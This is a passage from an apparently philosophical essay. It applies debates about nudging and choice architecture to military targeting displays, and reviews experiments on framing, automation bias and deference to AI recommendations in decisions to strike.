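Several critics make that objection. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that any arrangement of the dishes would affect some of Carolyn's students, and that unplanned influences can be as strong as planned ones. But they hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". If a trolley blocks a corridor, you take the same detour whether a porter forgot it there or someone placed it to bring you past their shop, but only in the second case has someone used you.

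Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, develops this into an objection about what he calls alien control. One agent has alien control over another if it can influence the other's life, even if it never does, and the other does not control that power. Till Grüne-Yanoff argues on similar grounds that merely authorising a government to nudge reduces its citizens' liberty. An unplanned cafeteria layout may make people eat badly, but it gives nobody power over them. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Hausman and Welch compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options, but knows about the law and chooses to obey it.

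Schmidt raises this objection but rejects it. Someone who wants to eat less sugar might give their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition that the partner returns it at a day's notice. The partner interferes but doesn't dominate, because the person who handed over the key still controls the arrangement. Schmidt thinks public nudges can be acceptable in the same way if citizens control them democratically and a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, detect them and understand their purpose.

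By this standard, a commander who chose the sorting rule and can change it is not under the designer's alien control in that respect, but one whose list follows a formula with hidden weights probably is. Disclosure would help, although it might not change any decisions. Schmidt cites a study in which telling people about a default in their instructions for future medical care did not make the default less effective. He welcomes this result because it means governments can nudge openly. If the same were true of a targeting display, a label stating the sorting rule could satisfy the demand for openness without changing the approval rate.

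Hausman and Welch would rather put nutritional information beside each dish than order the dishes by how healthy they are. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, replies that the food must still come in some order. She also doubts that people can receive information without being steered. She retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, whose client, Mrs Jones, was charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident and had to decide whether to take a plea deal. Simon went through the advantages and then the disadvantages, ending with the remark that a deal "wouldn't be total justice", and she was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then covered the same considerations in a different order, dwelt a little longer on the remote chance of jail and left out the remark about justice, and she accepted the deal. The case can't isolate the effect of order, because the second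 lawyer had more authority and had visibly reacted to her first answer with disbelief.

Lichtenberg also questions whether nudging imposes anything on the will, since people often want incompatible things. A diner may want both the cake and a long, healthy life, and a layout that puts fruit first serves the desire for health. Similarly, an officer may want to clear the queue before the shift ends but also to avoid killing bystanders. A screen that slows the officer down makes it harder to clear the queue but helps the officer avoid those deaths. But this reply works only if the designer has picked a desire the officer has.

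The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argues that influence is not inevitable, since people can overcome it. Simply asking them to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The political theorist T. M. Wilkinson suggests that a manager could randomise the layout, which would still influence customers but would not put them "under anyone else's control".

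### Carolyn and Naïve Bill

Ivanković and Moles argue that whether the critics are right about a given designer depends on what that designer knows. In their version, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict the effect of every available layout, including a random one and the one already in place. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she had to pick some layout and had a fairly good idea where any of them would steer her customers.

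Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and can predict the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have picked any other layout without knowing what it would do. It seems strange that the customer has no such complaint against Carolyn, who knows more. Ivanković and Moles explain this by distinguishing control over the cafeteria, which both have because they can move the trays, from control over the effects on customers, which also requires being able to predict them. Bill can avoid controlling the effects by choosing a different layout, but Carolyn controls them whichever layout she chooses.

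Their version of the inevitability argument therefore applies only to designers who can reliably predict the effects of every available arrangement, including the existing one. Such designers can't avoid controlling those effects, and it makes little moral difference whether they change the environment or leave it alone.

Ivanković and Moles continue Carolyn's story to support the point about leaving things alone. Protesters get her fired, and the remaining staff, who don't understand the effects of layouts, happen to set up almost the same one. A new manager, James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, foresees its effect and is happy to leave it unchanged. The customer has as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, even though James moved nothing. Ivanković and Moles hold the designer accountable in both cases because a designer who can foresee an effect can either cause it or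 prevent it.

Ivanković and Moles treat intended and foreseen effects in a similar way, though more tentatively. Suppose a manager prominently displays food with added iron, which benefits most customers but could badly harm those with haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. The manager doesn't want to hurt anyone but is still accountable for the harm. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people often judge a foreseen harm as if the agent had intended it. This is evidence about how people judge rather than whether they are right, and Knobe's subjects did not usually treat foreseen benefits as intended. Ivanković and Moles leave open how far reliable prediction reduces the importance of intention, and ask those who think intention still affects what is permissible to show why.

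Carolyn's predictions can occasionally be wrong, and they are about customers as a group, much as a casino can expect to profit without knowing which gamblers will stay at the roulette table. But she does need to understand her customers. In a town of meat eaters, she puts the vegan dish in the second most prominent place because people would notice and resist the steering if it were in the most prominent one. When there are few options, someone with no general expertise can be in her position. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence that red makes inmates more aggressive, can't choose a colour innocently.

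The weakest part of the account is the sharp line it draws between partial and complete knowledge. Ivanković and Moles consider Bridget, who can predict the effects of several layouts but not all of them. Control over the effects is not inevitable for her, since she could still pick a layout whose effects she can't predict. But if she understands nine layouts out of ten, it is hard to see why learning about the tenth should transform her moral position. Ivanković and Moles soften the result by adding that the more layouts she understands, the more good she would have to give up to avoid control, so her reason to avoid it becomes weaker.

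Even where the argument succeeds, it shows that design is permissible, not which direction it should take. Ivanković and Moles separate the form of an influence from its content. In their view, the customer can't complain that Carolyn chose a layout with its effects in mind, but can complain if she chose it to sell junk food. They deny that their argument supports Thaler and Sunstein's conclusion about welfare. It shows only that being unmodified does not count in an environment's favour.

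### Reflection and random layouts

Ivanković and Moles accept Mitchell's evidence but doubt that reflection can remove the problem. They imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts influence people and has her staff ask students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a student, takes the advice for a while. Then he gets busy with exams and friends, he stops noticing the posters, and the layout influences him again. People can't reflect carefully on every choice, so any layout will influence some of the people who use it.

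Jeff is an imperfect model for an officer, because a strike matters more than the choice of a sandwich and scrutinising recommendations is part of an officer's job. Mitchell's remedy could be quite effective for a unit that approves two strikes a week and has to write down a reason for each. It is less promising at the pace of the Iran campaign, in which US forces struck about 340 targets a day. An officer who types a reason for the hundredth time that day may be giving the decision as little thought as Jeff gives the poster.

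Ivanković and Moles have several answers to Wilkinson. Some things are hard to randomise. A landscape architect can't easily design a park at random, and a doctor has to choose some words to describe a treatment. A random draw might also produce a harmful layout, such as one that features the iron-rich food. A manager who rules that layout out has already begun to design, and might as well rule out the useless ones too. Banning behavioural experts from such jobs would be difficult to enforce, since knowledge of how layouts work keeps spreading. They concede, however, that it is sometimes possible to remove the designer's control, and that deliberate steering then needs a defence.

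A list of targets is one of the easier cases because software can shuffle five entries, so no designer chooses which target gains from coming first. Wilkinson is right that this removes a kind of control. But the designer is still responsible for choosing a shuffled list over one that puts, say, the least harmful strikes first, and someone who has tested both knows roughly how much more harm that choice will cause.

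### A designer who has tested the display

Targeting firms can learn what Carolyn knows by running trials. Suppose a firm shows the invented queue of five targets to 200 officers. Half see it sorted by time available, which puts the vehicle (D) first, and 60 of these 100 approve a strike on D. The other half see it sorted by fewest expected civilian deaths, which puts D fourth, and 35 approve. Over 100 similar queues, the firm should expect sorting by time to produce about 25 more strikes on vehicles like D. Each strike is expected to kill three civilians, so the extra strikes would kill about 75 more civilians. The software's label for D is right 64 times in 100, so about 16 of the extra strikes would hit what the label describes and nine would hit something else.

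Before the trial, the firm did not know how either list would affect approvals. Once it has the results, choosing between the lists means choosing between their approval rates. The firm can't defend itself by saying that it only sorted the list by time, or that officers were free to scroll down. By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, it is responsible for the predictable difference in approvals even if it chose the list for another reason, such as a tidier screen. The firm knows about rates, so it may be unable to say whether the list's order changed the decision on any particular strike. Whether that strike was still the commander's own decision is a separate question.

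The firm has not yet tested the alphabetical list, so strictly it is in Bridget's position rather than Carolyn's. To defend itself by claiming that it could not avoid steering officers, it would have to know the effects of every list it might have used. To be accountable, it only has to be able to predict the effects of the list it chose, which it already can.

The same reasoning applies to a ministry that buys the software. Ivanković and Moles note that a senior official can be in Carolyn's position without expertise, as long as the official can give orders to employees who can predict the effects. A ministry that receives the trial results and has the power to change the list therefore shares responsibility for it. A ministry that inherited the list from an earlier contract and decides to leave it alone is in James's position. A unit that sets the threshold without seeing the results controls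 the display but not, in this sense, its effects.

A designer might try to avoid this argument by running no trials. Ivanković and Moles offer little against that, because their argument covers only designers who can predict a layout's effects. Ordinary ideas about negligence provide a stronger objection. A drug company can't excuse a dangerous side effect by saying it never looked for one, and a designer who has reason to think that layout affects decisions to kill has at least as strong a duty to find out how.

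### Why the cafeteria's test does not fit

Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by whether it makes choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves. This test suits their cafeteria example, where the person who chooses the cake also eats it. On a targeting display, the commander chooses and other people die, so the commander's own welfare is close to irrelevant. The safeguard of an easy way out is limited in the same way, because it lets the commander ignore the top of the list with one click but gives the driver of a targeted vehicle no way to opt out.

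Sunstein and Thaler mention a variant, "libertarian benevolence", in which a designer uses defaults and framing to help vulnerable third parties, for example by making people organ donors unless they object. A list that puts the least harmful strikes first would fit this description fairly well, since it protects bystanders and leaves the commander free to choose. But a targeting display also exists to help an army kill some third parties, and benevolence towards those people can't be the test of whether it does that properly.

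The short 2003 paper suggests substitutes for cases in which a planner can't measure welfare directly, but these also transfer badly to targeting. One is to choose the arrangement that produces the fewest opt-outs, which here would be the display whose recommendations commanders refuse least often. A low refusal rate might mean that the recommendations were excellent, but a unit that approved every target after 20 seconds would also have no refusals. Another substitute is to follow what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, but Thaler and Sunstein admit that this is circular when the choice depends on the starting point.

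Intention may also matter more in targeting than in the cafeteria. Ivanković and Moles allow that it could affect what is permissible when someone inflicts harm as a means to a good end, and note that none of their examples involves harm of this kind. Many strikes do involve it. An army that bombs a command post usually intends to kill the officers inside, because their deaths achieve the strike's purpose. A designer who reorders a list so that commanders approve more such strikes may therefore be doing something morally different from James, who leaves an existing layout alone. The deaths of bystanders are more like the harm from the iron-rich food, since the designer can foresee them without intending them.

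Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that anyone who calls a choice flawed needs some standard of correctness. When the choice is about lunch, Thaler and Sunstein can at least appeal to what the diner would want on reflection. But a commander may, even on reflection, want to approve a strike that is unlawful or pointless. So a designer who says that one display leads to better decisions than another would have to appeal to facts about the strikes themselves, such as who is in the vehicle, what destroying it would achieve and who else would die.

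## Experiments on how presentation changes decisions to strike

The trial in which 60 of 100 officers approved a strike with one list and 35 with another was invented. Researchers have run real experiments on decisions to engage targets since at least 1990, first on air defence and more recently on drone strikes and AI recommendations. These experiments can show whether a designer's choices change what people approve, and by how much.

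These experiments, often cited together, varied four different things. With target B, the command post in the invented queue, for example, a researcher could present the same facts in a different order, describe the same confidence score as "0.71" or as "medium", add or remove the software's proposal to strike, or attribute that proposal to an intelligence officer instead of the software.

A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in a decision when the facts stay the same, so only changes in order or wording can produce one. A recommendation adds a fact, because the officer learns from it that a person or system has judged the target worth striking. Identifying the adviser adds another fact. Much of the evidence that people cite about framing therefore shows how advice affects decisions.

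### Air defence before modern AI

Air-defence crews receive evidence piece by piece, such as a radar track, a change of speed, and then a reply to a radio call. Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993), in *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment*, studied whether the order affects what experts conclude. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, and found that under certain conditions, Patriot officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions.

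In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a summary of the Patriot research, Adelman reports that the direction of the effect depended on whether officers could explain away the latest item. Suppose an aircraft is flying along a corridor reserved for friendly traffic and then leaves it. An officer who can think of an innocent reason, such as a storm, will tend to keep the first impression (a primacy effect), while one who can't will give more weight to the latest item (a recency effect). Adelman found that order could change the interpretation for two-person teams as well as for individuals.

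Some researchers doubted that this was a bias. An aircraft that turns towards a ship and then speeds up may fit a different pattern from one that speeds up and then turns, and an experienced officer may be right to react differently. Perrin, Barnett, Walrath and Grossman (2001), in *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, examined that explanation in naval air defence and reported that trained officers gave extra weight to the most recent information. The source of the order matters for a display, because a screen that lists an aircraft's speed above its heading introduces an order separate from the order in which the aircraft acted.

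*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared two kinds of machine help in a simulated air-defence task. Participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received information about the aircraft's status, and others received a recommendation. Both kinds of help improved performance when they were correct, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information. One likely reason is that people who receive only status information still have to work out what to do, and may notice as they do so that something doesn't fit.

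Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, found something similar with 18 participants in a targeting simulation. They compared software that only organised information with three kinds that also helped to make the decision, and varied how often the software was right. Reliable software made people faster. When the more reliable version made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if the software had helped to decide than if it had only organised the information. With the less reliable version, mistakes lowered accuracy under both kinds of help. A sample of 18 is too small to measure these effects precisely, but the pattern suggests that an aid that is usually right may leave people less prepared for its errors.

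### What adding a recommendation does

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report the biggest effect in the recent work, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed 135 people a series of eight grey images, each for 650 milliseconds. Half the images carried an enemy symbol and half a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

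The robot had said it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed at random. People reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when it disagreed and kept their answer 99 per cent of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, so most of the robot's objections were wrong, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent in the trials where it disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67 per cent and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is below chance.

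People changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, and those who changed it 49 per cent. They also could not check their answer, because the symbol had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create this uncertainty and say that it does not resemble real military identification. Their participants were civilians. Because nobody received advice from a human, the experiments can't show whether people were deferring specifically to a machine or would have deferred to any second opinion.

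*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds. A stranger came into view carrying a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

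Some clips had boxes and labels of the kind that vision software adds, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. In the first series, accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. Read as an ordinary logistic model, the published estimates for the higher-resolution clips imply that trainees were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Accurate "camera" labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but there was no sign that they did.

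A small effect could still have gone undetected. The estimated effect of correct labels in those clips was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. If the coefficients are again read as logistic, the average trainee was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the data are compatible with correct labels having raised or lowered that figure by eight or nine points, a shift that would matter a great deal across thousands of strikes.

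Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. They had warned trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. People also tend to trust what they see themselves over second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. A commander who approves a strike from a list usually has less to look at than these trainees did, and may have no video at all.

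Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people who could see the target, but only briefly. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

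Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, usually received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the advice as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

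In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets had more experience of AI, and they answered three years after the public did. They also did much better in the practice round, answering 77 per cent correctly against the public's 52 per cent, although the difference in question remained after adjustment for practice scores. Cadets are not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

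In the experiments with the robot and the aircraft, participants committed to an answer before they received advice, so the researchers measured how often advice changed a person's mind. This limits what the experiments can show about targeting displays. On Maven, the yellow box is already there when users first look at the video, so they see it before forming a view of their own. They might rely on the machine more or less than these participants did.

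### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

The largest experiments with military personnel compared the same kind of advice from two sources. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

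*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the added details "explainable AI" features and reports that they led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

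This study is the best available evidence on how military personnel respond to a realistic targeting interface, and it is evidence against the common assumption that they will defer to the machine. Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. It was also a simulation, so approving a strike killed nobody. If extra detail makes people approve more of the software's recommendations, that is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. The extra detail also gave participants more facts, so its effect was not purely due to framing.

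Other researchers have found little or no difference between human and machine advisers. In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched 6.5 per cent of the time with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice. For the public, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the cadets followed a human analyst about as readily as an algorithm, their mistakes may be due more to receiving advice at all than to receiving it from a machine.

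In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) let 62 US military cadets get to know an assistant before it advised them. For three months, the assistant helped the cadets in command exercises with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. It was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a moral dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war, and the assistant gave them written advice. After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49 per cent) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human (48 per cent).

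Some of the cadets with a robot were scornful of it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group they changed their decisions as often as the cadets with a human adviser, so what people say about trusting machines may be a poor guide to what they do. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The three months of shared work may also have reduced the distrust that people would feel towards unfamiliar software.

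The Israeli participants may have cared about the source, while the American cadets apparently did not, because the Israelis had to rely on somebody's intelligence about a particular target. The cadets were choosing between broad principles. It is reasonable to care more about where a claim comes from when you can't check it. Stakes alone can't explain the difference, because the cadets' dilemma involved millions of hypothetical deaths.

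### Wording, emphasis and appearance

Kahn and colleagues also varied how they described the adviser. They attributed half the advice to an analyst or algorithm that had "undergone extensive testing and training" on the task, and half to one that was "still undergoing testing". Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the more confident description, in 8.5 per cent of cases compared with 4.6 per cent. The description made little difference to the young, educated members of the public, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases. In the full sample of 9,000, which included older and less educated people, the confident description made switching more likely.

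The ratio between those figures is safer to use than the figures themselves, because the rates in the paper's summary table are about double those in its text. In the table, cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the trials with advice, and the public in 23 per cent. The lower figures in the text may be shares of all the trials with advice, rather than of the trials in each condition. If so, the comparison between the two descriptions would still roughly hold.

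This manipulation also changed more than wording. A system's test record is a fact about the system, and a cadet who relies more on a properly tested adviser is responding to that fact. An experiment on wording alone would describe the same adviser, with the same test record, in two equally accurate ways.

The dilemma that Tossell and colleagues used comes closer, because the options and the death tolls never changed. Cadets could save all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about six million people, or save all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about four million. They could also choose one of three compromises between these extremes. The adviser first urged them to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and later to minimise civilian deaths.

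After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The cadets followed one piece of advice further than the other. About a third of all 62 finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one cadet finished with an answer that protected civilians less.

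About half the group changed their minds when the emphasis changed but the numbers stayed the same. But the emphasis came as part of a recommendation from a familiar teammate, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Every cadet also heard the advice in the same order. Reversing the order would be necessary to find out whether the second message was stronger because it came last or because it agreed with what most cadets already believed. The experiment would also need a group that answered three times without advice, since some people change their answers simply because they are asked again.

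Holbrook and colleagues provide the cleanest test of appearance. In their online experiment, people received the same random advice in one of three forms. They reversed about two thirds of the identifications that the advice contradicted, and the adviser's appearance and manner changed that rate by less than four points. The rate was 67.9 per cent with an animated humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9 per cent with a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1 per cent with a version of that machine that showed its verdict in a text box. In the first experiment, whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no detectable difference.

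### How people can trust a machine too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because a machine gave it. The same person can show both tendencies, and researchers detect them with different comparisons. *Black Box Warfare* nevertheless presents its evidence of aversion as contrary to widespread fears of automation bias.

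Suppose an officer reviews 100 sound recommendations and 100 unsound ones from a human analyst, and then an equivalent set from software. Careful reading of the file would reveal the problem in each unsound recommendation.

| Recommendations | Approved when an analyst made them | Approved when software made them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound | 80 | 70 |
| 100 unsound | 40 | 30 |

In each row, the officer approves ten fewer recommendations from the software than from the analyst, although they are equally good, which is algorithm aversion. The officer also shows automation bias by scrutinizing the software too little and approving 30 unsound strikes that a careful look would have stopped. An experiment will detect only the aversion if it just compares the two columns, and only the automation bias if it just counts approvals of the software's unsound recommendations.

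The main comparison in the Israeli study, between the columns, gives good reason to doubt that officers defer to software more than to people, but it doesn't show that they scrutinise either enough. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people followed worthless advice from a machine. Their result would seem less specific to machines if people turned out to follow worthless advice from a human just as often.

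Kahn and colleagues tried to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion in one experiment. They classified 3.9 per cent of the cadets' easier trials with AI advice as automation bias and 44.4 per cent as algorithm aversion. The aversion figure for the public was 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the aversion figures probably exaggerate the difference a great deal.

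Kahn and colleagues probably overcounted aversion to AI advice, because they treated advice as followed only if the person switched answers. Their total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if it covered every easier trial in which cadets received AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice was right in about half of these, or roughly 258, and the paper counts 229 of them as aversion because the cadet did not switch. But a cadet whose first answer was right had no reason to switch. Since cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, in many of the 229 trials the cadet had probably already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their figures for automation bias don't have this problem, because a cadet who switched to a wrong answer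 can't have already agreed with the advice.

Real aversion to automated systems can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A display that led crews to distrust the system would have made that error more likely.

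Whether aversion to AI or over-reliance on it dominates seems to depend on the person and the situation. In their large public sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People who know a little may trust a system before they have learned how it fails. The system's record matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, much as Rovira and colleagues had found.

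Orders can also produce something that looks like automation bias. If a unit's procedures require officers to accept any recommendation above a certain score, an officer who approves one after a glance may be following orders. Kahn and colleagues make this point about procedures in general. They also think that early reports of Lavender's operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use probably reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. That conflicts with the accounts of anonymous officers who described a 20-second check. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was where to set the threshold, and a better screen for the officer approving recommendations would not have changed it.

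### How much of the effect is unavoidable

The first premise requires that presentation change decisions. Sometimes it does, but the size of the effect varies widely. When people had only a faint memory to go on, they reversed most of the identifications that random advice contradicted. Labels on a video had no detectable effect on trainees who could watch the scene. Describing an adviser as well tested nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, but had almost no effect on their civilian peers. These experiments give no support to an argument that treats a display's influence on a commander as constant.

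A defender of the argument could correctly reply that even a weak influence is still an influence, and that an experiment can only compare one display with another. The 25-point gap in the invented trial is the difference between the effects of two lists. It doesn't show how much each list influenced the officers, because there is no unframed list to compare them with. In that sense, the experiments don't refute the first premise.

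The experiments do undermine the stronger conclusion that designers cannot control the size of the effect. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference between human and machine sources. Crocoll and Coury found that wrong information did less harm when the aid reported the aircraft's status than when it recommended what to do.

There is least evidence on the choice that began the argument, which target to list first. Adelman and colleagues varied the order of evidence about an aircraft, not the order of several targets in a queue. The recent experiments varied the advice, its source, the amount of detail or the labels. No published experiment seems to have tested whether commanders approve different strikes when the same machine-recommended targets are listed in a different order. The closest evidence comes from the ballot studies.

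The workload in these experiments was also far lighter than that of a modern air campaign. The aircraft task had ten scored rounds, and the robot and video tasks had 12 each. That is too few to show whether an officer on the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift would be accepting whatever is at the top of the list or would have learned which recommendations to distrust.

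## Whether framing by itself removes authorship

Presentation sometimes changes a decision to strike, but experiments can't settle whether a commander whose decision changed is still its author. That depends on what authorship requires. The inevitability argument, applied to targeting, gives a short answer:

1. Every list, map or briefing frames the targets it presents.
2. If framing by itself removed authorship, nobody who decided from a list, map or briefing would be the author of the decision.
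3. Some commanders are the authors of decisions they made from lists, maps or briefings.
4. So framing by itself does not remove authorship.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 has to accept step 4. "By itself" means that framing would remove authorship whatever else was true of the decision. One authored decision made from a framed list would refute that claim.

*Who Holds the Reins*, from Stanford FSI, seems to treat framing as enough to remove authorship when it states, "Losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself." If this were literally true, hardly any general would ever have controlled their own reasoning, because generals have never had full control over how their staff arrange the options. The article also treats control over reasoning as a matter of degree, which is easier to defend.

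### Where a critic can resist

A thorough sceptic could deny step 3 and say that nobody has ever authored a decision made from a list. Medical ethics has a similar view. Some patients would accept an operation with a "90% chance of survival" but refuse the same operation if the doctor mentioned a "10% chance of mortality". According to Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed*, the philosopher Jason Hanna considers such a patient's consent invalid and tentatively concludes that consent never has moral force of its own. A similar sceptic about strikes would have to say that an officer who spends an hour on a file is no more the author of the decision than one who signs a stack of orders unread. The sceptic also couldn't blame software for taking authorship away from commanders, since they would never have had it.

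A better objection distinguishes framing from its effects. Every display frames the facts, because somebody arranged them, but the arrangement doesn't always change the decision. A critic may hold that commanders lose authorship of a strike when, and only when, it does. On this view, a commander who would have approved the strike anyway is still its author, so showing that framing is inevitable doesn't show that commanders always lose authorship.

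To answer the critic, a defender needs an example of a commander whom the arrangement influenced but who was still the author of the decision. Suppose an officer reads the file on the command post (B) first because it is at the top of the list, finds good evidence, considers the two expected civilian deaths and approves the strike. If B had been at the bottom, the shift would have ended before the officer reached it. The order changed the outcome, but the officer still weighed the reasons for the strike and approved it on that basis. The order seems only to have changed which decision the officer got to make, and it is hard to see why that decision would belong to anyone else. The example supports step 4 without relying on the claim that framing is unavoidable.

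### Wood on offloading the will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues most directly that decision-support software can take decisions away from the people who formally make them. The paper mainly defends autonomous weapons. Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over the decision.

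Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can find and attack them by itself. The soldier has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, knowing that the weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Wood regards the soldier as the author of what follows, even though nobody can intervene after launch.

Decision-support software proposes a target before the person has started to think about it. Wood argues that "decision-spaces become tainted" because this recommendation frames all the deliberation that follows. People also come to trust the software's judgement more than their own. In Wood's view, a person who simply defers has stopped acting as an agent, even if they formally approve every strike.

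But Wood concedes that not all decision-support software has this effect, and that design and training "can (and will) greatly affect" whether it makes someone a better judge of information or a cog in a machine. Since every design frames information, this concession implies that framing alone does not take the decision away. Wood's example of the soldier implies the same, since the soldier presumably learned about the tanks in the grid square from a map or report that somebody had arranged.

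A hypothetical case with three officers helps separate framing from deference. The software recommends a strike on B, but its label depends on a three-week-old report.

- Adams sees the recommendation first, reads the file, notices the date and refuses.
- Baker studies the evidence first and decides against the strike, then sees the recommendation and approves because the machine must know better.
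- Clark hears the recommendation from an intelligence officer and approves without asking anything.

Adams has the strongest claim to authorship, despite being the only one who started from a machine's recommendation. Baker formed an independent view and then abandoned it, and Clark deferred to a person. Wood's charge is therefore mainly about deference, which the order of judging may encourage but does not guarantee. Letting the human judge first isn't a complete remedy either. In the experiments with the robot adviser, people answered before hearing its advice and still reversed most of the answers it contradicted.

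Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe several causes of deference. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion. Another is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", in which people build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Someone shown a list of targets can easily see what is on it but has to make an effort to think of alternatives.

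Other causes have little to do with the screen. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous Israeli source who said that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. They also point out that an officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong may take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Reordering the list would not remove that incentive.

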